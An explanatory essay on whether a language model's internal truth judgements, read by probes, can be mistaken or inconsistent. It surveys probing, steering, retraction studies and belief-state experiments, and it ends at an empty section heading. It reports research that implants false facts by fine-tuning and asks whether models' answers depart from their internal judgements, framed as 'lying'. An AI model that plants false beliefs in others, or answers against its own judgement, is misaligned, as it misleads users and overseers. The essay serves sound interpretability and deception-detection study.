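# Whether a language model's internal judgement of truth can be wrong or inconsistent when it is measured perfectly

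## What it means for a language model to judge a statement true

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. As it does so, it computes many internal states that never appear in its output, and some of these distinguish true statements from false ones. An internal truth judgement is a state that marks a statement as true or false, or as more or less likely to be true, and that can influence what the model writes. Researchers can often read these judgements from a model's internals, but the judgements may be mistaken.

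In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) took Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose parameters Meta has published, and trained it further on documents claiming that professional bakers heat the oven to 450°F for cakes. The usual temperature is 350°F. The retrained model then used the higher figure in a rough estimate of a bakery's costs. If a state inside the model now marks the 450°F claim as true, a perfect measurement of that state will give "true" even though the claim is false. The model may not have such a state for this claim, however. When the researchers measured truth from the model's internals, most of the implanted claims came out as true, but the result was weakest for the most implausible claims, including this one.

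A model's internal judgement can therefore be wrong even when it is measured perfectly, because better measurement removes only measurement errors. A model's judgements can also be inconsistent with one another, since measuring each one accurately does not make them agree. We still need to explain how false and contradictory judgements arise in a model, and how to distinguish a measurement error from an accurate measurement of a mistaken judgement.

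Studies of internal states mostly use open-weight models (models whose parameters are published) with up to about 70 billion parameters. Evidence about the newest commercial models comes mostly from their answers.

### Activations and probes

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of computations called layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two steps at each layer. A mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's vector. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to assign a probability to every possible next token. For the input "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a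 high probability and "banana" a low one. The vector at one layer and one position in the text is called an activation, and in real models it contains thousands of numbers.

Information in these models flows only from earlier words to later ones, so the place to look for a judgement is near the end of a sentence. When a model processes "The earth is round", only the vector for "round" can draw on the whole sentence. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) therefore takes activations from the last word. It also uses late layers, since a model presumably has to work out the grammar and meaning of a sentence before it can assess it.

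A probe is a small classifier that receives an activation and tries to read some property from it, in this case truth. It never sees the sentence itself. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes the claim they are contemplating. The simplest kind is the linear probe:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, a vector of d numbers. The vector w holds d weights, one for each number in h, and w·h is the dot product w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d. The constant b shifts the point at which the probe switches from "false" to "true". The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The output p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true, and researchers usually count the statement as "true" if p is above 0.5.

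Training a probe means finding good values for w and b. The researcher collects statements known to be true or false and labels the true ones 1, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", and the false ones 0, such as "Rome is the name of a country". The researcher then runs each statement through the language model, whose parameters stay fixed, and records the activation. The probe computes p from the activation and receives a penalty that grows with the distance between p and the label. The penalty is usually −ln p for a true statement and −ln(1 − p) for a false one, so an output of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11 if the statement is true and 2.30 if it is false. An optimisation procedure adjusts w and b until the total penalty stops falling, and the researcher then tests the probe on statements not used in training.

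The test is more informative if the new statements are about a new subject. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell assembled 6,084 statements on six subjects, such as animals, companies and chemical elements, then trained probes on five subjects and tested them on the sixth. The procedure is the same as for linear probes, although theirs were small networks of several layers. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated it on LLaMA 30b, an open-weight model with 33 billion parameters, the probes classified between 69% and 97% of statements correctly, depending on the subject and the layer. The top figure came from an added set on capital cities that overlapped with the training material. These scores suggest that the probes had found something more general than a list of facts, but the same probes did badly on statements containing the word "not".

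A linear probe also has a geometric meaning, which is easiest to see if activations have only two numbers instead of thousands. Each statement is then a point on a sheet of paper. If the true statements gather towards the upper right and the false ones towards the lower left, the weights w form an arrow, called the truth direction, that points from the false region towards the true one. The probe's threshold is a straight line at a right angle to the arrow. With w = (2, 1) and b = −3, a statement at the point (2, 1) gives w·h + b = 4 + 1 − 3 = 2, and p is about 0.88. A statement at (0.5, 0.5) gives −1.5, and p is about 0.18. Moving a point along the arrow changes p, but moving it parallel to the threshold line does not.

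A mass-mean probe finds a direction even more simply, by drawing an arrow from the average of the false points to the average of the true points. According to the LessWrong post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts*, Samuel Marks and colleagues found that this worked on new statements at least as well as logistic regression, the standard way of fitting the formula above. They also found that shifting activations along the arrow changed the model's own evaluations of truth. This second result matters more, since a direction could separate true from false statements and still play no part in what the model does. The two-dimensional picture has limits, though. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that a model might distinguish truth from falsehood in ways that correspond to no single direction at any one layer.

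### The judgement, the reading and the answer

Four things are easy to confuse. Ground truth is whether the statement is true, regardless of what any model represents. The internal truth judgement is the model's own state, and the probe's reading is an estimate of that state. The model's answer is the text it produces when asked. The statement "Bakers heat the oven to 450°F for cakes" is false in every row of the following table, and the rows show some combinations of the other three.

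| Internal judgement | Probe's reading | Model's answer | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | The model is mistaken and the probe reads it correctly |
| True | False | True | The model is mistaken; the probe matches the world and misreads the model |
| False | True | False | The model is right and the probe misreads it |
| False | False | True | The model is right, but its answer departs from its judgement |

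Ordinary training does not prevent a probe from matching the world while misreading the model. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster who is paid for accurate stock predictions and whose only source is an uncle who is always wrong. The forecaster reverses whatever the uncle predicts, so the forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, yet they are the opposite of what he thinks. Similarly, a probe's training penalises it for departing from the labels but not for departing from the model's own judgement.

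Probe fidelity is how often a probe's reading matches the model's own judgement. It equals the share of statements the probe classifies correctly only where the model's judgements are themselves correct. Slocum and colleagues use this difference to study implanted facts, which are false claims that researchers deliberately train or prompt a model to treat as true. They train a probe on ordinary facts, where the model is presumably right, and apply it to the implanted ones. If the probe makes many errors against ground truth, they take this as a sign that the model believes the false claims. The inference is reasonable as long as the probe still reads the same internal state on the implanted claims.

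Asking a model whether a statement is true is a poor substitute for measuring its internal judgement. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a model asked about its beliefs probably produces an answer that suits the question and its training, rather than reporting a stored judgement. Everything in the prompt can affect that answer, so no wording of the question avoids the influence of the conversation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role in it, and that a change of context easily changes their beliefs as well as their answers.

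### Accuracy, consistency and coherence

Accuracy is how close a model's judgements are to ground truth. A model that marks ten statements as true or false and gets nine right has an accuracy of 90%. If the judgement is a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, a scoring rule measures its accuracy. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the credence and the truth value, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better. A credence of 0.8 has a Brier score of 0.04 if the statement is true and 0.64 if it is false.

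Herrmann and Levinstein ask for a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster does best on average only by reporting their real credence. The Brier score meets this condition. If the real credence is q and the forecaster reports x, the expected penalty is q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x². Its slope is 2(x − q), so the penalty is lowest when x = q.

A set of true-or-false judgements is logically consistent if all of them could be correct together. A model that judges "All birds can fly", "Penguins are birds" and "Penguins cannot fly" all to be true is therefore inconsistent. Any two of these judgements could be correct together, so comparing them only in pairs would not reveal the inconsistency.

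For credences, the counterpart of consistency is probabilistic coherence, which means obeying the axioms of probability. No credence may be negative, a certain truth gets 1, and the credence that one of two incompatible statements is true equals the sum of the credences in each. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of the number of stars in the Milky Way. Nobody knows whether it is even or odd, but it has to be one of the two, so the two credences must add up to 1. A model with a credence of 0.7 in "even" and 0.5 in "odd" is therefore incoherent. Consistency and coherence concern how judgements relate to each other, so a researcher can check them without knowing whether any of the statements is true.

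### When an internal state counts as belief-like

A probe trained on enough data will nearly always find some pattern. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether the pattern resembles a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

To count as a belief under the accuracy standard, a model's internal state has to be accurate only on subjects where one would expect the model to be right, so it can still be wrong about others. Herrmann and Levinstein draw here on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that interpreting a stranger's speech has to start from the assumption that the stranger is mostly right. An interpreter would begin with plain matters, such as whether it is raining, and accept that the speaker might be wrong about monetary policy. The other reason for the standard is that beliefs are worth attributing to a model if their truth helps to explain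 its success.

They considered a less strict requirement, that the model's beliefs be reasonable given its evidence, and they concede its philosophical appeal. People control a model's training data and could trick it into terrible beliefs that were reasonable given its evidence. The cake experiment is a small example. They still chose to require accuracy because it is much easier to test.

High accuracy alone does not show that a probe detects truth. Researchers have to train and test probes on settled, unambiguous claims, and for such claims truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by the scientific community. A probe that detected one of these properties instead of truth would also score well.

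Coherence requires a model's judgements to be logically consistent, or nearly so, and its credences to come close to obeying the axioms of probability. It also requires the same verdict on paraphrases, such as "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup". If a model's readings on equivalent sentences differed widely, it would be hard to say what its view was. A method that reads a judgement on each of two statements should also work on the statement that joins them with "and". Coherence has the same weakness as accuracy, because properties other than truth can satisfy it.

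Uniformity is the requirement that the same method of reading a model's judgements works across subjects. In the two-dimensional picture, the arrow for statements about cities should point the same way as the arrow for statements about plants. Herrmann and Levinstein call this requirement pragmatic. A model could track truth with a different arrangement for each subject and still have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could use a probe trained on cities to find out what the model represents about a job applicant. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence against uniformity in existing models, where the direction seems to change even between closely related classes of statement.

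The standard of use requires that the model rely on the state when it produces its output, as an agent relies on a belief. Suppose a person is leaving the house in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. A researcher then pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end of the truth direction. If the model switches to the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the state as a belief. The forecaster's predictions fail the same test as an account of the uncle's mind, since the uncle relied on his own predictions when he bought his stocks. Use is difficult to establish in general because a model's behaviour depends on more than its beliefs. For example, a model that aims to deceive also does better with true beliefs, but its answers look quite different from those of a model that aims to inform.

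Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four standards as matters of degree. The point of attributing beliefs is to explain and predict what a system does, and the attribution becomes gradually more useful, with no threshold, the better a state meets the standards. People do not have perfectly coherent beliefs either, and they still explain one another's behaviour by what they believe. The graded coherence standard therefore allows a belief-like state to contain contradictions, which a strict version would rule out by definition.

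Some accounts of representation require the possibility of error. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses it, and it can misrepresent the property. Herrmann and Levinstein leave the last condition out of their own list as redundant, because any state that assigns truth values can assign the wrong one.

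### Whether language models have beliefs at all

Some researchers deny that language models make judgements of truth that could be measured. Emily Bender and colleagues described a language model in 2021 as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model does not really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". On his view, the model contains knowledge only as an encyclopedia does, and it would be a figure of speech to say that Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi lies south of Rwanda.

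Levinstein and Herrmann reply to this argument that we can't infer how a system works from what it is for. An investor may care only about profit, but she still has beliefs about companies, because she uses them to make a profit. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and they track the truth in many areas as a by-product. Similarly, a model whose only task is to predict the next word may do better at it by keeping track of what is true.

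The reply shows that next-word prediction does not rule out beliefs, and its authors claim no more than that. They cite work on evolution in which organisms do better without accurate beliefs, or without any beliefs, so one cannot assume that truth is useful. They also admit that they have not fully answered the sceptics' other objection, that a language model has no model of the world for its beliefs to be about. They think that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

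The answer also depends on what a belief is. On a representational view, a system believes something only if some internal structure expresses it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* instead follows Daniel Dennett, for whom a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief predicts what the system does. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents, which are systems that use natural-language representations, could have beliefs under a wide range of philosophical theories. The exception is psychofunctionalism, which defines beliefs partly by a system's internal constitution and so might rule them out in a system built so differently from a human being.

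The most recent evidence concerns the predictive view and comes only from models' answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked sixteen questions about each case, including requests for a probability, bets at various odds and plain decisions. They assumed that all sixteen answers depended on a single hidden number between 0 and 1, a degree of belief. They inferred this number from some of a model's answers and used it to try to predict the rest.

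For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their decisions often changed when the same choice was presented as a bet. When the best models were asked once for a probability, their answer had more than 90% of the predictive power of the inferred belief.

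This is some evidence against the view of Herrmann and Levinstein, who doubted in 2024 that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs, partly because a model cannot collect its winnings from a bet. The bets in Smolin and Wilder's experiment were only verbal, but the strong models' choices were still coherent. Smolin and Wilder remark that a sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that the models believe anything. The result also does not show that any such beliefs are correct, because a number can predict how a model will bet on a patient's diagnosis whether or not the patient is ill.

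We can ask whether a model's internal judgements are wrong or inconsistent without settling this dispute. Anyone who objects to the word "belief" can use "truth-tracking state" instead, meaning a state that tends to vary with the truth of statements and that influences what the model writes. Thermometers have no beliefs, but even when someone reads them carefully, one can be three degrees off, and two on the same wall can show different temperatures.

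## What a perfect measurement would show

A perfect measurement of a language model's internal truth judgement must meet three conditions. It must be exact, so that a credence of 0.7 gives a reading of 0.7. It must measure the internal state that influences what the model writes, not something that merely varies with that state. It must also be taken in the context of interest, because a model may mark a statement as true in one conversation and as false in another.

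Anyone who runs an open-weight model can record every activation without error, which nobody can do with a human brain. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this perfect access is only to the low-level numbers, and that the algorithm those numbers implement remains opaque. It is harder to find out which combination of thousands of numbers makes up the model's judgement of truth, and whether the same combination still does so in another context.

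### How accuracy and fidelity combine

Let a be a model's accuracy, the share of some statements it judges correctly, and let f be a probe's fidelity, the share of the model's judgements it reads correctly. A researcher cannot observe a or f directly, but can measure the probe's observed accuracy, which is how often its reading matches ground truth.

A reading can match ground truth in two ways. Either the model judges correctly and the probe reads the judgement correctly, or the model is mistaken and the probe misreads the mistake, which turns it back into the right verdict. If the errors are independent, so that the probe misreads mistaken judgements as often as correct ones, these cases have probabilities af and (1 − a)(1 − f). Therefore:

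observed accuracy = af + (1 − a)(1 − f)

With 1,000 statements, a = 0.9 and f = 0.8, the model judges 900 correctly, and the probe reads 720 of those judgements correctly. The model misjudges the other 100, and the probe misreads 20 of those judgements, so these 20 readings match ground truth. In total, 740 readings match ground truth, and the observed accuracy is 74%.

When f = 1, the second term disappears and the observed accuracy equals a, so a perfect probe would score 90% on this model. The remaining 100 errors are in the model's judgements, so a probe could score higher only by measuring some of those judgements incorrectly.

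Ground-truth labels do not reveal a and f separately, since there is one equation and two unknowns. All of the following cases produce an observed accuracy of 90%:

| Model's accuracy (a) | Probe fidelity (f) | Mistaken judgements per 1,000 | Misread judgements per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.947 | 0.947 | 53 | 53 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 900 | 1,000 |

The third row sets a and f equal and solves a² + (1 − a)² = 0.9. The last row resembles the forecaster who reverses the predictions of an uncle who is nearly always wrong. If we assume that a and f are both above one half, we can rule this row out. The observed accuracy then cannot be higher than either a or f, because the formula is equivalent to 2 × (observed accuracy) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2f − 1). Under this assumption, a score of 90% would mean that the model and the probe are each right at least 90% of the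 time.

However, this guarantee depends on the errors being independent, which is doubtful when a probe has been trained on ground-truth labels. Suppose a and f are both 0.9. If the errors are independent, the observed accuracy is 82%. But if the 100 judgements that the probe misreads are exactly the 100 that the model gets wrong, the observed accuracy is 100%, which is the result that training on labels rewards most. Nobody could tell from this score that the probe had misread every one of the model's mistakes.

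### Choosing a probe by its accuracy

Many features of a model's activations may vary with truth, and training a probe on labels favours whichever feature, or combination of features, matches the labels best. Suppose a model has two such features. The first determines the model's answers and is right for 85% of statements. The second tracks whether a statement resembles text from reference works. It matches ground truth for 95% of statements but has no effect on what the model writes. Training will tend to pick the second feature. In every 100 statements, the first feature makes 15 mistakes and the second makes 5, so the probe misses at least 10 of the 15 mistakes that affect the model's answers.

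Selecting for coherence has a similar bias. If the state that guides a model's answers marks both a statement and its negation as true, a researcher looking for coherent readings will reject it and choose a more consistent feature. A researcher who counts only accurate and coherent states as judgements could therefore conclude that models rarely make false or contradictory judgements, when the search had excluded such judgements.

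Herrmann and Levinstein reply that true beliefs on easy questions are only a practical starting point. Once a method reliably identifies these, researchers can extend it to systematically false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein think this would be particularly valuable because a model may be consistently wrong about one area while its overall performance looks satisfactory. They also allow researchers to use statements that a model probably gets wrong, but expect these to be unusual for highly capable models.

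This reply answers the objection that the standards rule out mistakes by definition, but a practical difficulty remains. On easy questions, the state that guides a model's answers and a more accurate rival give nearly the same readings, so researchers can't use those questions to determine which one a probe has found. The two differ on hard questions, where researchers would rely on the probe to learn something new.

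An accurate probe can easily mislead, as an early debate shows. By 2023, researchers had noticed that probes were often slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, and some concluded that models "lie". *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper et al., 2023) examined this idea by comparing the answers of GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both very weak by today's standards, with a linear probe's readings on three sets of questions. For GPT-J, the probe's accuracy was 71.0%, against 50.4% for the model's answers, on true-or-false claims written by crowdworkers; 88.6% against 84.1% on science exam questions; and 62.5% against 61.8% on yes-or-no questions from web searches.

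Liu and colleagues distinguished three sources of disagreement between a model's answers and a probe. In confabulation, the model gives a confident wrong answer while the probe is uncertain. In what they called "deception", the model gives a confident wrong answer while the probe is confidently right, though they did not claim that the model intends to deceive. In heterogeneity, the probe and the answers each do better on different questions.

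Most disagreements were cases of confabulation or heterogeneity. "Deception" was common only among the crowdworkers' claims. The probe also made many errors on those claims, and the researchers acknowledged that a better prompt might have changed the answers there substantially. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. On the science questions, a weighted average of the probe's and GPT-J's probabilities scored 90.5%, higher than either alone. The answers therefore drew on some information the probe had missed, so it is hard to treat the probe as a record of everything the model knew.

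### Retracted answers

A probe that reads a model's judgement rather than the truth should predict what the model does even when the model is wrong. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested this by studying retraction, where a model says, without being asked, that the answer it just gave is wrong. They used three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Olmo2 7B.

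The researchers asked each model for a person with a given profession and birthplace, such as a politician born in New York City, or for a child of a celebrity's parent. They collected the model's wrong answers, such as "Hillary Clinton" to the first question, and asked it separately where she was born and what her profession was. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies contradicted it, so the model had the knowledge to reject the answer. They then put the question and the wrong answer back into the model's context and let it continue writing.

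The models rarely retracted their wrong answers. Llama retracted 26% of them on professions and birthplaces and 15% on celebrities' children, while the other two models retracted between 1.5% and 13%. When a model did retract an answer, that answer was wrong 77% to 99% of the time.

To find out why retraction was so rare, Yang and Jia trained linear probes on 2,400 right and wrong answers to unrelated quiz questions. They applied the probes to the activation at the end of each answer in the retraction test. The readings separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, but were much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. The model was more likely to retract answers with low readings. Two measures of the model's uncertainty barely predicted retraction, scoring 0.518 and 0.533 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

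These probes score poorly against ground truth, but they succeed in predicting when a model will retract an answer. This suggests that they measured the models' internal judgement reasonably well, and that the models often internally marked their wrong answers as correct when they gave them.

The researchers also changed this state directly, using a technique called steering. They took the direction that a mass-mean probe would use, which runs from the wrong quiz answers to the right ones, and moved the activation at the answer's last token along it. The models retracted more than 70% of all answers when steered towards "wrong" and almost none when steered towards "right".

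Steering affected retractions partly by changing whether Llama kept writing after an answer. Without steering, Llama stopped after the name in 74% of the birthplace cases. Steering towards "right" raised this to 99%, while steering towards "wrong" lowered it to 0.2%, with the model going on to add details such as the person's birthplace. To check that this was not the only cause, the researchers added the word "is" after each name so that Llama had to continue. Steering towards "wrong" then made it retract 97% of the wrong answers, but half of its retractions were of correct answers. The steering had changed what the model treated as correct without making it better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

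Further training had a different effect. After Yang and Jia trained Llama on examples that affirmed right answers and rejected wrong ones, it retracted 85% of its wrong birthplace answers, though a larger share of its retractions were now mistaken. The original probes also matched ground truth more closely, without being retrained. The observed accuracy in the formula probably rose because a had risen.

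GPT-4-turbo wrote the wrong answers in the probes' training data, so the probes may work less well on the kinds of mistakes a model makes itself. This could partly explain why their readings matched ground truth poorly, but not why they predicted retraction. The researchers also chose the layers and strength of the steering by hand, and nearly all their tests involved short factual answers. In a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, the readings again predicted retraction better than correctness, but less strongly.

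The experiment also shows why the context of a measurement matters. When asked separately, a model could give a birthplace that ruled out its own answer, yet its internal state while answering often represented that answer as correct. The contradicting evidence comes from the model's replies, not a second internal measurement, but a perfect measurement taken during the separate question might reveal little about the state that controls whether the model retracts its answer.

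### Beliefs that researchers can calculate

Researchers can test how faithfully a probe measures a model's judgements without assuming that those judgements are true. They can steer the model, or implant a false claim in it and check whether the probe's output changes to match. They can also build a small artificial world, calculate what an ideal observer in it should believe, and compare a network's activations with that belief instead of with the truth.

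Shai, Marzen and colleagues did this with hidden Markov models in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. One of theirs has three states and three symbols, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the symbol that matches its state (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

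An observer who sees only the symbols can hold a belief b, which is a list of three probabilities, one for each state. After a new symbol x, Bayes' rule gives the updated belief:

b′ = bT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of bT⁽ˣ⁾)

The table T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of moving from one state to another and emitting x, for every pair of states. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the observer starts with a probability of one third for each state and sees A. The belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). The process may change state before the next symbol, so the probabilities shift to about (0.773, 0.114, 0.114). The observer then sees B, which the three states emit with probabilities 0.075, 0.85 and 0.075. Multiplying each state's probability by its chance of emitting B gives (0.058, 0.097, 0.009), and dividing by the sum gives about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

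The ideal observer now favours state 2, and will be wrong in 41% of such cases. After the sequence A, A, B, the ideal belief still gives state 1 a probability of 54%, so if the process has just moved to state 2, the best possible belief favours the wrong state. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), a benchmark built on such processes, notes that a network cannot usually infer the hidden state exactly from the visible symbols. A belief can therefore be coherent and follow correctly from the evidence but still favour something false, and an exact measurement will show that belief as it is.

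Shai and colleagues trained a small network of the same type as a language model on these symbols, without showing it the hidden states. They then fitted a linear map from its activations, which had 64 numbers each, to the three probabilities of the ideal belief. The ideal beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the map's readings reproduced it closely. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the map to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the activations, the readings collapsed to a point at the centre of the triangle.

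A second process allowed a stricter test, because many of its 36 possible beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. The network's readings still distinguished these beliefs. The distances between readings closely matched the distances between ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers, so a probe on any one layer would have missed it.

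### When an exact reading comes from the wrong variable

Shai and colleagues read beliefs from the network but did not test whether it uses them. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this on the same trained network in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They used a probe to push the activations towards a chosen belief and checked whether the network's predictions changed as that belief implied.

They compared two ways of fitting a probe. Ordinary least squares, the usual method for fitting a line, looks only for the smallest error. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ for large weights. If we describe the activations by directions that vary independently of one another, the weight that a probe gives to each direction is:

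weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples, and λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares. If the activations have a variance close to zero along a direction, even a tiny covariance can give that direction a large weight. With ordinary least squares, a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001 give a weight of 10. If λ/n is 0.1, that weight falls to about 0.01, while the weight of a direction with a covariance of 1 and a variance of 5 only falls from 0.20 to 0.196.

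The least-squares probe read the ideal belief almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of about 0.0001, compared with 0.004 for the best ridge probe. But using the least-squares probe to change the activations had virtually no effect on the network's predictions. The error between the actual predictions and those implied by the chosen belief was 0.21 with the least-squares probe and 0.002 with the ridge probe. More than 90% of the least-squares probe's squared weight lay on a single direction in which the activations hardly varied.

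Emneby and colleagues tested both probes on held-out data, but this did not expose the problem in this network. The least-squares probe still read the belief about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe and still had no influence. A researcher who chose the more accurate probe would have picked the one that read the wrong variable.

The same thing happened with the birth years of famous people in Llama 2 7B. The researchers replaced one person's component along the probe's direction with another person's, then measured how far the model's predicted decade was from the second person's decade. With the least-squares probe, the squared error was 13.7, the same as with no replacement. The ridge probe reduced it to 7.1. In this case, testing on new people did reveal that the least-squares probe was unreliable.

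These experiments concern quantities such as beliefs and dates. Most truth probes are logistic classifiers, which the mathematical argument does not cover. The argument also shows only that least squares is prone to this error, and does not prove that ridge regression finds the variable a network uses. Emneby and colleagues had to choose λ by measuring the effect of interventions. Still, they have produced a clear case in which a probe gives a nearly exact number without finding the variable the network uses.

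### From small networks to language models

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) applies the method to text closer to ordinary language. A model trained on text generated from eight hidden states represented a noisier version of the ideal observer's belief. The researchers scored their readings against both that ideal belief and the true hidden state. The two scores can differ. One control model represented the ideal belief poorly, yet its readings still identified the true state more often than chance.

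In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. They gave each model 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov processes, with no further training. After enough letters, linear probes could read the ideal belief from the activations, with R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer.

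They then fitted a separate map from beliefs to activations and used it to replace the belief at the last ten positions with a different one. This map never divides by the variance of an activation, so it avoids the weakness of least-squares probes. When they intervened in the last third of the layers, the models' predictions moved towards those that the new belief implied. Inserting an unrelated belief did not produce this shift.

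The evidence that these models use the belief is incomplete. Part of any such belief is a prediction of the next letter, and Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that this part alone could explain the change in output. They also chose processes that the models could predict well, and some of their results were weaker or absent in the smallest model.

Researchers cannot yet compare a model's belief with an ideal belief for ordinary language. Shai and colleagues explain that calculating the ideal belief becomes intractable as the process generating the data grows, and that a belief about everything relevant to a text would have more dimensions than an activation has numbers, so a model could hold it only in compressed form. Nobody can calculate, for example, what credence a model should have in a claim about baking cakes after reading a large part of the internet. To find out whether a probe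 has found the model's judgement on such a claim, researchers have to rely mainly on interventions and on predictions of what the model will do.

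## How a model comes to represent a falsehood as true

A language model learns by predicting text, and this training rewards it as much for predicting a false sentence as for predicting a true one. The model can therefore come to represent a falsehood as true if its training text contains errors, gives only one side of a question, or includes very little about an obscure subject. It can also be wrong about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date on which its training text ends. Researchers can also deliberately train a model on falsehoods to study the process under controlled conditions.

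Any of these could change what a model writes without changing its internal judgement. To explain why the judgement may change too, we first need to explain why a system that only predicts text would represent truth at all. Most of the evidence in this section comes from the activations and answers of open-weight models.

### Why predicting text rewards a representation of truth

True statements may tend to occur near true statements, and false ones near false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) calls this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. A web page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most pages to add that the Earth is flat. A model that recognises the first claim as false can assign a higher probability to the second appearing, and so predict the page better.

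They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked 71,274 events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were false. If false events occurred at random, two events from the same article would both be false in 0.044% of cases, but the actual rate was 0.09%, about twice as high. This support is indirect because labels of this kind usually record whether the article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place would contain a "false" event but no false statement.

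To isolate the effect, Ravfogel and colleagues generated artificial sequences of four items: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo" would be an example. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A network that has memorised the correct attributes but ignores the first pair can do no better than give "Tokyo" a probability of about ρ. A network that checks the first pair can be nearly certain of "Tokyo" after "France, Paris", and can spread its probability evenly over all attributes after "France, Rome". When there are many possible attributes, checking the first pair reduces the average prediction penalty by:

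H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit when half of the sequences are true, 0.72 bits when 80% are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are true. It falls to zero when every sequence is true, because the first pair then gives no information about the second.

The simplest network they studied has one layer, and it detects a false pair by cancellation. When it reads "France", it adds a component for "Paris" to the activation and subtracts one for "France". When it reads an attribute such as "Paris", it subtracts the "Paris" component and adds the "France" one. After "France, Paris", these components cancel. After "France, Rome", four components remain, with "Paris" and "Italy" positive and "France" and "Rome" negative. If each component has size 1, the remainder has a squared length of 0 after the true pair and 4 after the false one.

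The network then divides the activation by its length, a step called normalisation that real language models also use in some form. Suppose the part of the activation that includes the prediction of the next attribute has a length of 1 and is at right angles to the remainder. After a true pair, the total length is 1 and the division changes nothing. After a false pair, the total length is √5, or about 2.24, so the prediction shrinks to about 0.45 of its original size and the network becomes less confident. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that normalisation also lets a linear probe separate true pairs from false ones in this network, which would be impossible without it.

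In another experiment, a one-layer network with all its parameters free to change was trained on sequences of which 99% were true. It memorised the attributes within about 1,000 batches of training examples, and then predicted the correct second attribute even when the first pair was false. A probe began to separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the network began to lower its confidence after a false pair. Small networks trained on pairs of English sentences went through the same two stages.

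The evidence from a real language model is more limited. Llama 3 8B assigned about 4.5 times less probability to the correct final word of a statement when the statement followed two false sentences rather than two true ones. Moving the model's activations towards the true end of the truth direction raised the probability again. The hypothesis predicts both results, but they do not show that Llama computes truth by cancellation. Ravfogel and colleagues think real models are unlikely to use the same mechanism, and expect that truth directions can also arise in other ways.

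### Repeated errors and missing evidence

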